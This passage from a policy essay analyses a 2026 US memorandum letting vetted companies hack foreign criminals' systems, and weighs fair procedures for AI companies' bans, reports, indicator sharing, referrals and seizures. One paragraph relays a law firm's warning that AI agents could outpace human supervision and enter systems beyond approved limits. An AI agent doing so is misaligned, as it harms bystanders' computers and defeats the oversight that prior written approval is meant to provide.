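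American permission also has no effect on the law of the country where a server is located. The main international treaty on cybercrime, which the United States has joined, requires its members to make unauthorized access a crime. Experts who spoke to The Record recalled that Italy arrested a Chinese citizen who was on holiday and extradited him to the United States, where prosecutors accuse him of working for a company that hacked Americans on behalf of the Chinese government. A foreign prosecutor could make almost the same accusation against an American contractor.

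The US government could avoid this problem by asking the other country for consent. Allies might well agree, but their own police could then often do the job instead. Countries where officials protect the criminals are more likely to refuse.

Together, these arguments make a poor case for letting a company decide on its own to break into attackers' computers, because the company would get much of the benefit while strangers bore much of the risk. There is a better case for paying companies to carry out operations that a government has chosen, as long as someone independent can review the government's choice.

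### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

Trump's programme is supervised in this way. In the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, he directed the National Coordination Center, part of a homeland security task force, to authorize vetted American companies to carry out two types of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a system to collect information. In an effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or data. In *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, the lawyers Cooper and Chertoff (2026) consider the arrangement closer to traditional defence contracting than to earlier proposals for hacking back. They expect more participation from defence contractors and small specialist firms than from companies that criminals have attacked.

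The target can be any foreign group that commits "cyber-enabled crime" against the US government, Americans or American interests. The memorandum excludes a group only if it is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under that government's direction. Officials must assume that neither exclusion applies unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise.

CSIS interprets this as a ban on targeting any group associated with a state, but the word "wholly" makes the exclusion much narrower. According to the US Treasury, Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the Russian gang Evil Corp, worked for Russia's security service while the gang also stole for profit. Such a gang takes some orders from the state but is not wholly under its direction, so the programme could target it. Cooper and Chertoff think the presumption may even signal that such proxies are a priority. The presumption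 spares officials months of intelligence work and lets operations start sooner, but it makes an accidental clash with a foreign government more likely.

The memorandum sets no clear limit on what counts as a crime either. When asked, Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, could not rule out that the programme could be used to spy on foreign groups that try to influence American politics, though he hoped existing law would forbid it. This matters to anyone an AI company connects with an influence operation. The Latin American researchers who unknowingly worked for Russians, for example, could find that the group they had joined was a target.

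Two executive directors run the programme, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. They must review every proposed operation and give the company written approval and directions before it acts. Each can approve operations by their own department after coordinating with the other, and the memorandum does not specify what happens if they disagree.

The memorandum calls for procedures that let the departments require a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which a company would forfeit if it broke its contract. The departments could choose not to require one, although press reports have presented the bond as automatic. Losing $1 million could ruin a small security firm but would have little effect on a large technology company. The memorandum doesn't reserve any of the money for people whose computers the company damaged.

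If a company discovers it has exceeded its approved limits, for instance by unintentionally targeting an American or a computer in the United States, it must stop. It must then follow "minimization procedures", which normally restrict the use and storage of information collected by mistake, and tell the coordination center, which informs the Justice Department. Nobody has to tell the computer's owner. The rule's examples all concern Americans or American systems. A clinic in Brazil would benefit from the rule only if the damage went beyond what officials had approved.

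The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The Record takes this to mean that officials will not approve such operations at all, but Cooper and Chertoff point out that the text does not say whether someone more senior could. If "likely" has its ordinary meaning, the directors could also approve an operation with a one in five chance of seriously injuring a hospital patient. However, a company must report a reasonable belief that an operation "may" have one of these prohibited results, so officials could learn of the danger and call the operation off.

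Crowell & Moring warns that AI tools will soon act faster than people can supervise them and could exceed the approved limits. That would make prior written approval a weaker safeguard, because the officials who sign a plan may not know which systems an AI agent will enter while carrying it out.

### Who checks the officials?

The memorandum's strongest check is that a company can't attack a target without an official's agreement. But the officials who approve an operation also run the programme and have an interest in its success. The Justice Department helps select targets, receives reports of mistakes and decides whether to prosecute anyone for them.

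The directors must report on the programme within 180 days (by 8 February 2027) and annually after that. They report to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director, who both work for the White House. The memorandum doesn't require a version for Congress or the public, although other laws may entitle some committees to information. CSIS points out that it isn't clear which of the homeland security, justice or intelligence committees should oversee the programme. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, objected that the administration should have worked with Congress to settle the legal authority and procedures first.

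A judge is involved only if another law requires it. The memorandum calls for the Justice Department to review any activity that is directed at an American or otherwise raises constitutional or international obligations, and to make sure it gets "any necessary authorization, judicial or otherwise". Kikta complained that the text protects Americans against accidental but not deliberate targeting. This clause gives Americans somewhat more protection than he suggests, since the government generally needs a warrant to search an American's computer. Foreigners abroad generally can't rely on the Fourth Amendment, so an operation against a foreign gang's server in Moldova might never come before a judge. A contractor might need only an official's signature to destroy such a server, whereas Google needed a court order to redirect IPIDEA's domains.

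Under a clause that is standard in presidential directives, the memorandum gives people who are harmed no enforceable right. The clause leaves existing rights in place, so a damaged business could in theory still sue, but it would first have to find out who had broken in, and surveillance operations are meant to remain undetected. The federal law under which people sue the government for negligence also excludes claims that arise abroad and claims over the acts of independent contractors.

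The programme's legal basis is also uncertain. Bailey stressed that the memorandum creates no new powers, because a president can't override the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The memorandum appears to rely on section 1030(f) of the Act, which exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement or intelligence agency. Cooper and Chertoff report that no court has squarely decided whether this protects a private company working for such an agency. Police have usually disrupted botnets with a court's approval, with foreign partners or both, so judges have rarely had to decide how far the exemption reaches.

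Either contractors' employees or bystanders will lose out, depending on how the courts interpret the exemption. If it doesn't cover contractors, their employees may have committed a crime even though they followed instructions. The current Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute people for operations it approved, but federal charges can usually be brought for up to five years, and a later administration might decide to prosecute. If the exemption does cover contractors, a bystander probably can't sue them under the Act, because the Act would not have forbidden what they did.

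According to Cooper and Chertoff, the Supreme Court recently made clear in a case against the military contractor Fluor that contractors can't claim the government's immunity for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorize. This gives companies a good reason to follow their instructions. But Defense One notes that the public text doesn't specify who is responsible if a contractor follows an approved plan and the intelligence behind it proves wrong. The company could then blame the government, the government could be immune, and the owner of the damaged computer could get no compensation.

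### Progress since August

The two directors had until 11 October to write the operating procedures, which should settle how they identify targets and approve operations. No public version seems to have appeared by early December. They may still have met the deadline, because a classified annex governs part of the process and the memorandum doesn't require them to publish the rest.

Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still preparing the programme and had not settled how to pay or protect companies. Geller (2026) reports in *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics* that Cairncross, who had earlier played down the idea of private offensives, now argued that the programme would benefit all Americans. There is no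 public sign yet that a company has carried out an operation.

Congress does not seem to have passed any law to support the programme. CSIS wants Congress to give participating companies broad legal protection for a year and then reconsider. This would attract more companies, but it would remove much of the pressure on them to be careful while the procedures are newest. A law could avoid this by protecting companies that follow their instructions and requiring the government to compensate bystanders.

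Without such a law, the companies best able to do the work may not take part. Bailey (2026) argues in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* that executives of companies large enough to make a difference are unlikely to accept such poorly defined legal and operational risks. American law also lets service providers take certain steps to protect themselves, but Bailey thinks they can't use those powers when acting for the government. If he is right, the programme may attract mainly small firms with less to lose, which would also be less able to pay for any damage they caused.

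CSIS favours a pilot that would begin with narrow targets, such as criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. That seems a sensible place to start, because officials could count the money they recovered and return any taken from the wrong person. They could not restore a bystander's files if an operation destroyed the only copy.

### How an AI company's evidence could lead to a break-in

An AI company could contribute to an intrusion without joining the programme. The memorandum lets participating companies make commercial agreements to obtain threat information that other businesses have collected in their normal work, and then use it to propose operations. The memorandum doesn't mention AI companies, but its terms don't exclude them, and their investigators collect this sort of information.

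Suppose OpenAI had sold what it learned about the romance scammers in Cambodia to a participating security firm. The firm could have used the scammers' network addresses and account names to find their server and propose wiping it. If the directors had approved, the firm would have broken in. OpenAI might never have learned what happened, even though its judgement about a group of ChatGPT accounts had started the process.

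Evidence strong enough to ban a user may be too weak to justify breaking into their computer. If an AI company passes on a suspicion without saying how unsure it is, a contractor may treat it as fact. If the attackers had used a stolen API key, the contractor might even break into the computers of the key's owner.

If the Stored Communications Act applies, it restricts sharing conversations much more than sharing names and connection records, the details that help someone find a computer. But a court might treat a contractor as part of the government and apply the stricter rules for government access.

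The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies that exchange certain threat information, and the memorandum adds nothing to that protection. Cooper and Chertoff wrote in September that Congress seemed likely to extend the Act only until 11 December. If it expires, AI companies will have a legal reason to share less of this information.

But the agreements are commercial, so an AI company might be able to charge for its findings, which would give it a reason to read more of its users' conversations than it needs to protect its own service. If it searched conversations at a contractor's request, it might also become an agent of the government under the Fourth Amendment. Participating companies must disclose their agreements to the coordination center but not to the public, so users could not tell whether their provider had signed one. No AI company appears to have announced such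 an agreement.

An AI company that wants to keep sharing indicators could reduce these risks by contract. It could forbid recipients from using its information to break into computers without its consent, and require them to pass on its stated level of confidence and any later corrections.

### Other countries keep the power for the state

Other democracies have also decided that defending their own networks isn't enough, but they have mostly given public officials the power to break into attackers' computers. Under a law that Japan passed in May 2025, police and the Self-Defense Forces may enter and disable servers used in serious cyberattacks, normally after an independent commission approves. Private companies' role under the law is mainly to supply information and report incidents. Dutch police have been able to hack suspects' computers in serious cases since 2019, with permission from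 an investigating judge. Since 2021, Australia's federal police have been able to disrupt data to prevent serious crimes, under warrants from a judge or tribunal member.

Officials in these countries can misidentify a server as easily as a contractor can, and a foreign government may resent their intrusion just as much. But each of the three laws requires someone outside the police to review an operation, usually before it begins, and the officers who carry it out don't have a contract to renew. The American programme could require independent approval and still use private companies. Even with that approval, a contractor who entered a server in Tokyo without Japan's consent would probably be breaking Japanese law.

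## What procedure would be fair for each kind of action?

A Dutch judge can examine each police request to hack a suspect's computer because such requests are fairly rare. Nobody could review chatbot bans that way, because Anthropic alone imposes more than ten million in half a year. A fair procedure for bans has to take much less work per case than one for hacking, and American constitutional law has a method for deciding how much procedure is enough.

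### The balancing test

The method comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man who received disability benefits. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that Eldridge had recovered. It wrote to him with its reasons and let him respond before the payments stopped. He argued that the Constitution also entitled him to a hearing first, and lost by six votes to two. The Court weighed three factors:

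- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure leads to a mistake, and how far an additional safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

Eldridge could get a hearing later, and back pay if he won. Disability decisions usually depend on medical reports, which doctors can explain in writing, so the Court thought earlier hearings would prevent few mistakes and cost a lot.

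The test binds governments, not companies, so it is only a guide here. It also needs adjusting, because the Court gave "substantial weight" to the judgement of the officials who had designed the procedure, on the grounds that Congress had put them in charge. An AI company deserves less deference, since it keeps the money it saves by skipping a safeguard while other people suffer from any resulting mistake.

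Another difficulty is that the test works with averages. The Court wrote that procedure should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Justice William Brennan pointed out in his dissent that the family in this case had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to creditors, and were all sleeping in one bed.

Still, Eldridge received a summary of the evidence and a chance to answer it before he lost his benefits, and many chatbot users don't get that much even after they are banned.

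### Reasons for each person, or checks on the whole system?

People who study online moderation disagree about which safeguards are worthwhile. The Santa Clara Principles, which a group of academics, lawyers and activists drew up in 2018, emphasise protecting the individual user. Under them, a company should tell a suspended user which rule they broke, what content broke it and how the company found it. Someone who took no part in the original decision should hear any appeal, consider new information and explain the result. Companies should also publish figures on suspensions. The second version, New America's *The Santa Clara Principles 2.0* (2021), covers any enforcement action against a user's content or account.

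The best argument for this approach is that the accused person often knows something nobody else does. An innocent explanation for a suspicious payment may appear nowhere in the company's data. The moral argument is that a person who has lost their livelihood deserves an answer about their own case, even if the company is usually right. A company can also learn about its mistakes from appeals. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), notes that appeals also reveal how well users understand the rules.

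The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks this approach promises more than it can deliver. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Douek argues that adding ever more individual review produces "accountability theatre", because companies make the most important decisions, such as how sensitive to make a detector, before any individual case arises. Mistakes are unavoidable at this scale, so in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) Douek asks what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error a company should prefer.

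Appeals also give a distorted picture of a company's mistakes, because people care more about their own posts than about other people's. In an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, Douek cited figures from the Oversight Board, the body that reviews some of Meta's decisions. For every person who asked it to remove someone else's post, 20 asked it to restore their own. She saw no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up.

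Her argument is especially strong for malicious networks. A scammer who loses an account can appeal, but the people he would have cheated don't know they have an interest in the outcome. And a reviewer who reads only one scammer's polite translated messages might well reinstate him.

Douek would therefore put more effort into preventing mistakes. She wants companies to publish plans for enforcing their rules, submit to audits, and separate the staff who apply the rules from those with other incentives, such as lobbyists and growth teams. An AI company could use the same separation to stop its sales staff from protecting a large customer, or its policy staff from choosing which competitor to accuse.

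Klonick replies in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that individual decisions are part of the system, so reformers shouldn't have to choose between reviewing those decisions and overseeing the system. She warns that audits can also be just for show, citing research on a factory where closer observation made workers better at hiding what they did. She objects to Douek's proposal that a government agency oversee the quality of moderation, because nobody agrees on what "quality" means and the agency could use it to control speech.

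Twelve large companies endorsed the Santa Clara Principles, but the Santa Clara Principles coalition says only Reddit had fully implemented them by the time of the 2021 revision. In *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, Carolina Are studied how banned users experienced the automated appeals on Instagram and TikTok, and found "concerning loopholes". Douek could take this as evidence that appeals are just for show, but the coalition could answer that companies have hardly tried proper appeals.

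They disagree most about an empirical question, whether detailed reasons and human review correct enough mistakes to justify the expense. Douek told Hendrix that she would like to see data before assuming that human reviewers are more accurate. A company could test the effect of detailed reasons by giving half of its banned users a specific reason and the other half a generic one, then comparing how many innocent people in each group recovered their accounts. No AI company appears to have published such an experiment.

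Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If human review took ten minutes per appeal, the company would have needed about 64 full-time reviewers. That seems affordable for one of its size, although a complicated network would take longer than ten minutes to review.

### Forty accounts, three of them innocent

An invented example shows how the balance changes with each action. A company links 40 accounts to a romance scam. Scammers use 37 of them, which contain scripts, demands for money and parts of a shared ledger. The other three belong to a translator who keeps a separate account for each client. She uses the same small payment provider as the scammers, and her work looks a little like theirs because she translates letters for couples who don't share a language.

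The company's judgement is right for 92.5% of the accounts, but the evidence is overwhelming against 37 of them and supports only a weak suspicion about the other three. The company should therefore assess each account on its own evidence and treat the shared payment provider as a reason to look more closely.

**Banning.** This example uses invented costs to work out when the closer look should happen. The scam takes $3,000 a day from its victims. A second investigator would take a day, cost $600, and have an 80% chance of recognising that the translator is innocent. A permanent ban would cost the translator $2,000, and a one-day suspension would cost her $200.

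| Procedure | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Ban all 40 accounts without a second look | $2,000 |
| Review first, then ban | $3,000 + $600 + 20% of $2,000 = $4,000 |
| Suspend at once, then review within a day | $600 + 80% of $200 + 20% of $2,000 = $1,160 |

Suspending first is cheapest because the scam is still running. If the scammers had stopped operating and nobody was losing money, reviewing first would cost only $1,000 and be slightly better. The company should tell the translator about the suspension immediately so she can explain the payments and warn her clients.

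**Publishing a report.** The public can learn how the scam works without learning who paid through which provider. The company should drop the three doubtful accounts from its count and name a person only if the name would help readers protect themselves. It should normally ask that person to respond before publication.

**Sharing indicators.** The scammers' web addresses and distinctive scripts would be much safer to share than the name of the payment provider, because every company that received the name might start to suspect the provider's honest customers. A shared indicator should carry a level of confidence and an expiry date. The company sharing it should also record who received it, because it can't withdraw the indicator later without that record.

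**Referral.** The ledger gives the company good reason to tell the police about the 37 accounts, if the law allows it. The company should leave the translator's details out of the file. If it has already sent them, it should retract them in writing, although it can't make the police delete their copy. A threat to someone's life would justify a referral the same day, on much weaker evidence than a theft would require.

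**Seizing infrastructure.** If the scammers' website and the translator's own site are both subdomains of one hosting firm's domain, seizing the whole domain would take down her site too, as happened to No-IP's customers. The judge should ask what else uses the domain and appoint a lawyer to represent the absent users. A reputable hosting firm should get a confidential warning, since it may be able to remove the scammers' site and leave the others up.

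**Breaking in.** A company shouldn't break into a computer on its own authority. A contractor working from the original list of 40 accounts might enter the translator's laptop, which also holds her clients' letters. Even with a government's approval, a break-in would be hard to justify if bans, bank warnings and a seizure might stop the scam.

The next table is an analysis that applies the balancing test to the six actions. It goes well beyond what laws or company policies generally require.

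| Action | Evidence needed | Who reviews it | When to give notice | What to publish | Remedy for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Signs of fraud in the account itself; a link alone justifies only a short suspension | A second investigator within a day, and someone new on appeal | At once | Bans, appeals and reversals for each rule, with audit results | Restored account, data and payments; a corrected detector |
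| Public report | Separate support for each claim; near-certainty before naming a person | An editor outside the investigation, and an outside expert if the report names anyone | Before publication, unless a warning would endanger someone | How sure the company is of each claim, and why | A correction as prominent as the accusation |
| Sharing indicators | A trait that very few honest users have | A specialist who checks how many other accounts have it | With the reasons for the ban, or after a fixed delay | How many indicators the company shared and withdrew | A withdrawal sent to every recipient, who then rechecks its own bans |
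| Referral | Reasonable suspicion of a serious crime; less for a threat to life | Legal and safety staff, on the same day in an emergency | Once it no longer endangers a person or an investigation | Referrals by country and type of crime | A written retraction to the authority, with a copy to the user |
| Seizure | Proof of criminal use and a search for honest users, for each domain | A judge, with a lawyer for absent users | Beforehand to a reputable provider; immediately afterwards to everyone else | The court papers and the number of bystanders affected | Service back within hours; compensation from a bond open to bystanders |
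| Break-in | The same for each computer, plus a good reason why milder steps won't work | A judge or independent commission | To the computer's owner, after the operation | Yearly totals of operations, mistakes and damage | Repairs and compensation from the government that approved it |

### Explaining a ban without training the scammers

A message saying "we linked your accounts through your payment provider" would help the translator clear her name, but it would also show the people running 37 scam accounts what to change next time. During the consultation on the Santa Clara Principles, GitHub said that detailed notices can be counterproductive with spam and botnets. The revised principles let companies make exceptions for spam, phishing and malware if their rules state them clearly.

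But an exception for scammers would take away the translator's right to an explanation, because the company has wrongly classified her as a scammer and she needs to correct that error. Four alternatives reduce this problem.

*Delayed notice* protects an investigation while police trace money or other companies look for related accounts. It can't hide a ban, which the user discovers at the next login, so it is useful mainly for referrals and shared indicators. It needs a deadline, because investigators can nearly always find a reason to extend the delay.

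*A summary of the evidence* can give the rule, the dates and the general type of link. A notice saying "Billing information connects your accounts with accounts used for fraud in April" would leave out the provider's name but still let the translator explain herself. Scammers would learn something from it, but those with 37 accounts can already change one thing at a time and see which accounts stay open. The company should be more secretive about traits that are easy to change, such as a phrase in a prompt, than about those that are hard to change.

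*A confidential independent reviewer* could read everything, including what the company withholds from the user. British courts use a similar arrangement in some national security cases. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence but normally can't discuss it with the person afterwards. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that detained suspects must still know enough about the allegations to instruct this lawyer effectively. Users would likewise need to know enough to help the reviewer. A reviewer who couldn't ask the translator about her payments might never learn that many freelancers in her city use the same provider. Independent review is also expensive, so it makes most sense for accusations, non-urgent referrals and bans on whole organisations.

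*Random audits* of bans that nobody appealed give scammers no information. Suppose a company randomly picks 1,000 of a million such bans, and new reviewers judge 20 of them to be wrong. The error rate is then probably between about 1% and 3%, or 10,000 to 30,000 people wrongly banned. At half an hour per case, the audit would take one person about three months.

Such an audit would also settle arguments that appeal statistics can't. In *Mathews*, the parties quoted reversal rates of 58.6% and 3.3% for the same benefits system, depending on which decisions they counted. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that such "bare statistics" rarely measure fairness well. However, the audit's reviewers may misread the same messages that the original reviewers did. The company could test them by including accounts whose owners it already knows to be innocent or guilty.

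An audit by itself helps only the people in the sample. If the sample includes one of the translator's accounts, the company should look for every other ban based on the same payment provider. A successful appeal should trigger the same search. Douek distrusts appeals, but this would make them provide some of the systematic correction she wants.

Summaries and audits require few enough resources to use routinely. They complement each other because a summary helps people who complain, and an audit finds people who have given up on complaining.

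### How well do existing watchdogs work?

Companies would apply these safeguards themselves, so someone outside has to check that they do. Outside bodies already monitor social media companies, with mixed results.

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known model. Its members are independent, but Meta created it and funds it through a trust. The Board's first decision about an account ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the permanent ban but criticised Meta for reviewing the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

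The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on the case, largely from users who said they didn't understand their own bans or thought them wrong. It couldn't help them because its charter doesn't let users appeal disabled accounts to it. Meta had chosen this case, and the Board received no statement from the banned user. Meta imposed the ban in 2025, and the Board issued its decision in June 2026, at least five months later.

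A body like this is therefore too slow and too selective to help the translator. It is better at using individual cases to improve the rules for everyone. The Board suggested that Meta consider long but temporary suspensions when there are mitigating circumstances, and that companies tell users whether automation or a government request contributed to a decision. A similar board for AI companies should be able to choose its own cases, including some at random, because a company is unlikely to refer the cases that embarrass it most. It would also need access to the company's files. In 2021 the Oversight Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment.

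Auditors can examine far more cases, but the company usually selects and pays them. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme under Facebook's settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, and found its controls effective for the two years to February 2017. Facebook knew during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data. An auditor who checked only procedures might also approve of the company in the translator's case, because it followed its method for linking accounts. The auditor should draw its own sample of bans and judge whether they were right, and a regulator should approve the choice of auditor.

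Unlike a board or auditor, a regulator can demand documents and impose fines, but it tends to be slow. The European Commission opened an investigation of X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. An investigation that long can't help someone who needs an account back this week, but it can change a company's general practice.

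Klonick's worry about government control is more serious for influence operations than for romance scams, because a regulator with access to the files could learn who had written against the government. It would be safer to let the regulator check whether a company follows its published rules and reports its error rate honestly, without giving the regulator access to users' identities or political opinions.

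Verified researchers could provide another check if companies let them examine case files on a secure system with the names removed. Facebook's experience suggests the researchers would find mistakes. In 2021 it admitted that data it had given academics left out about half of its American users, after an Italian researcher noticed that the numbers didn't match another Facebook report. Years of research had relied on the faulty data.

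This kind of access has its own dangers. Cambridge Analytica got its data from an academic who had collected it through a Facebook app. Removing names may not be enough to make a chatbot conversation anonymous, so researchers should be able to take away their findings but not the conversations. A company that gives them access shouldn't be able to veto what they publish.
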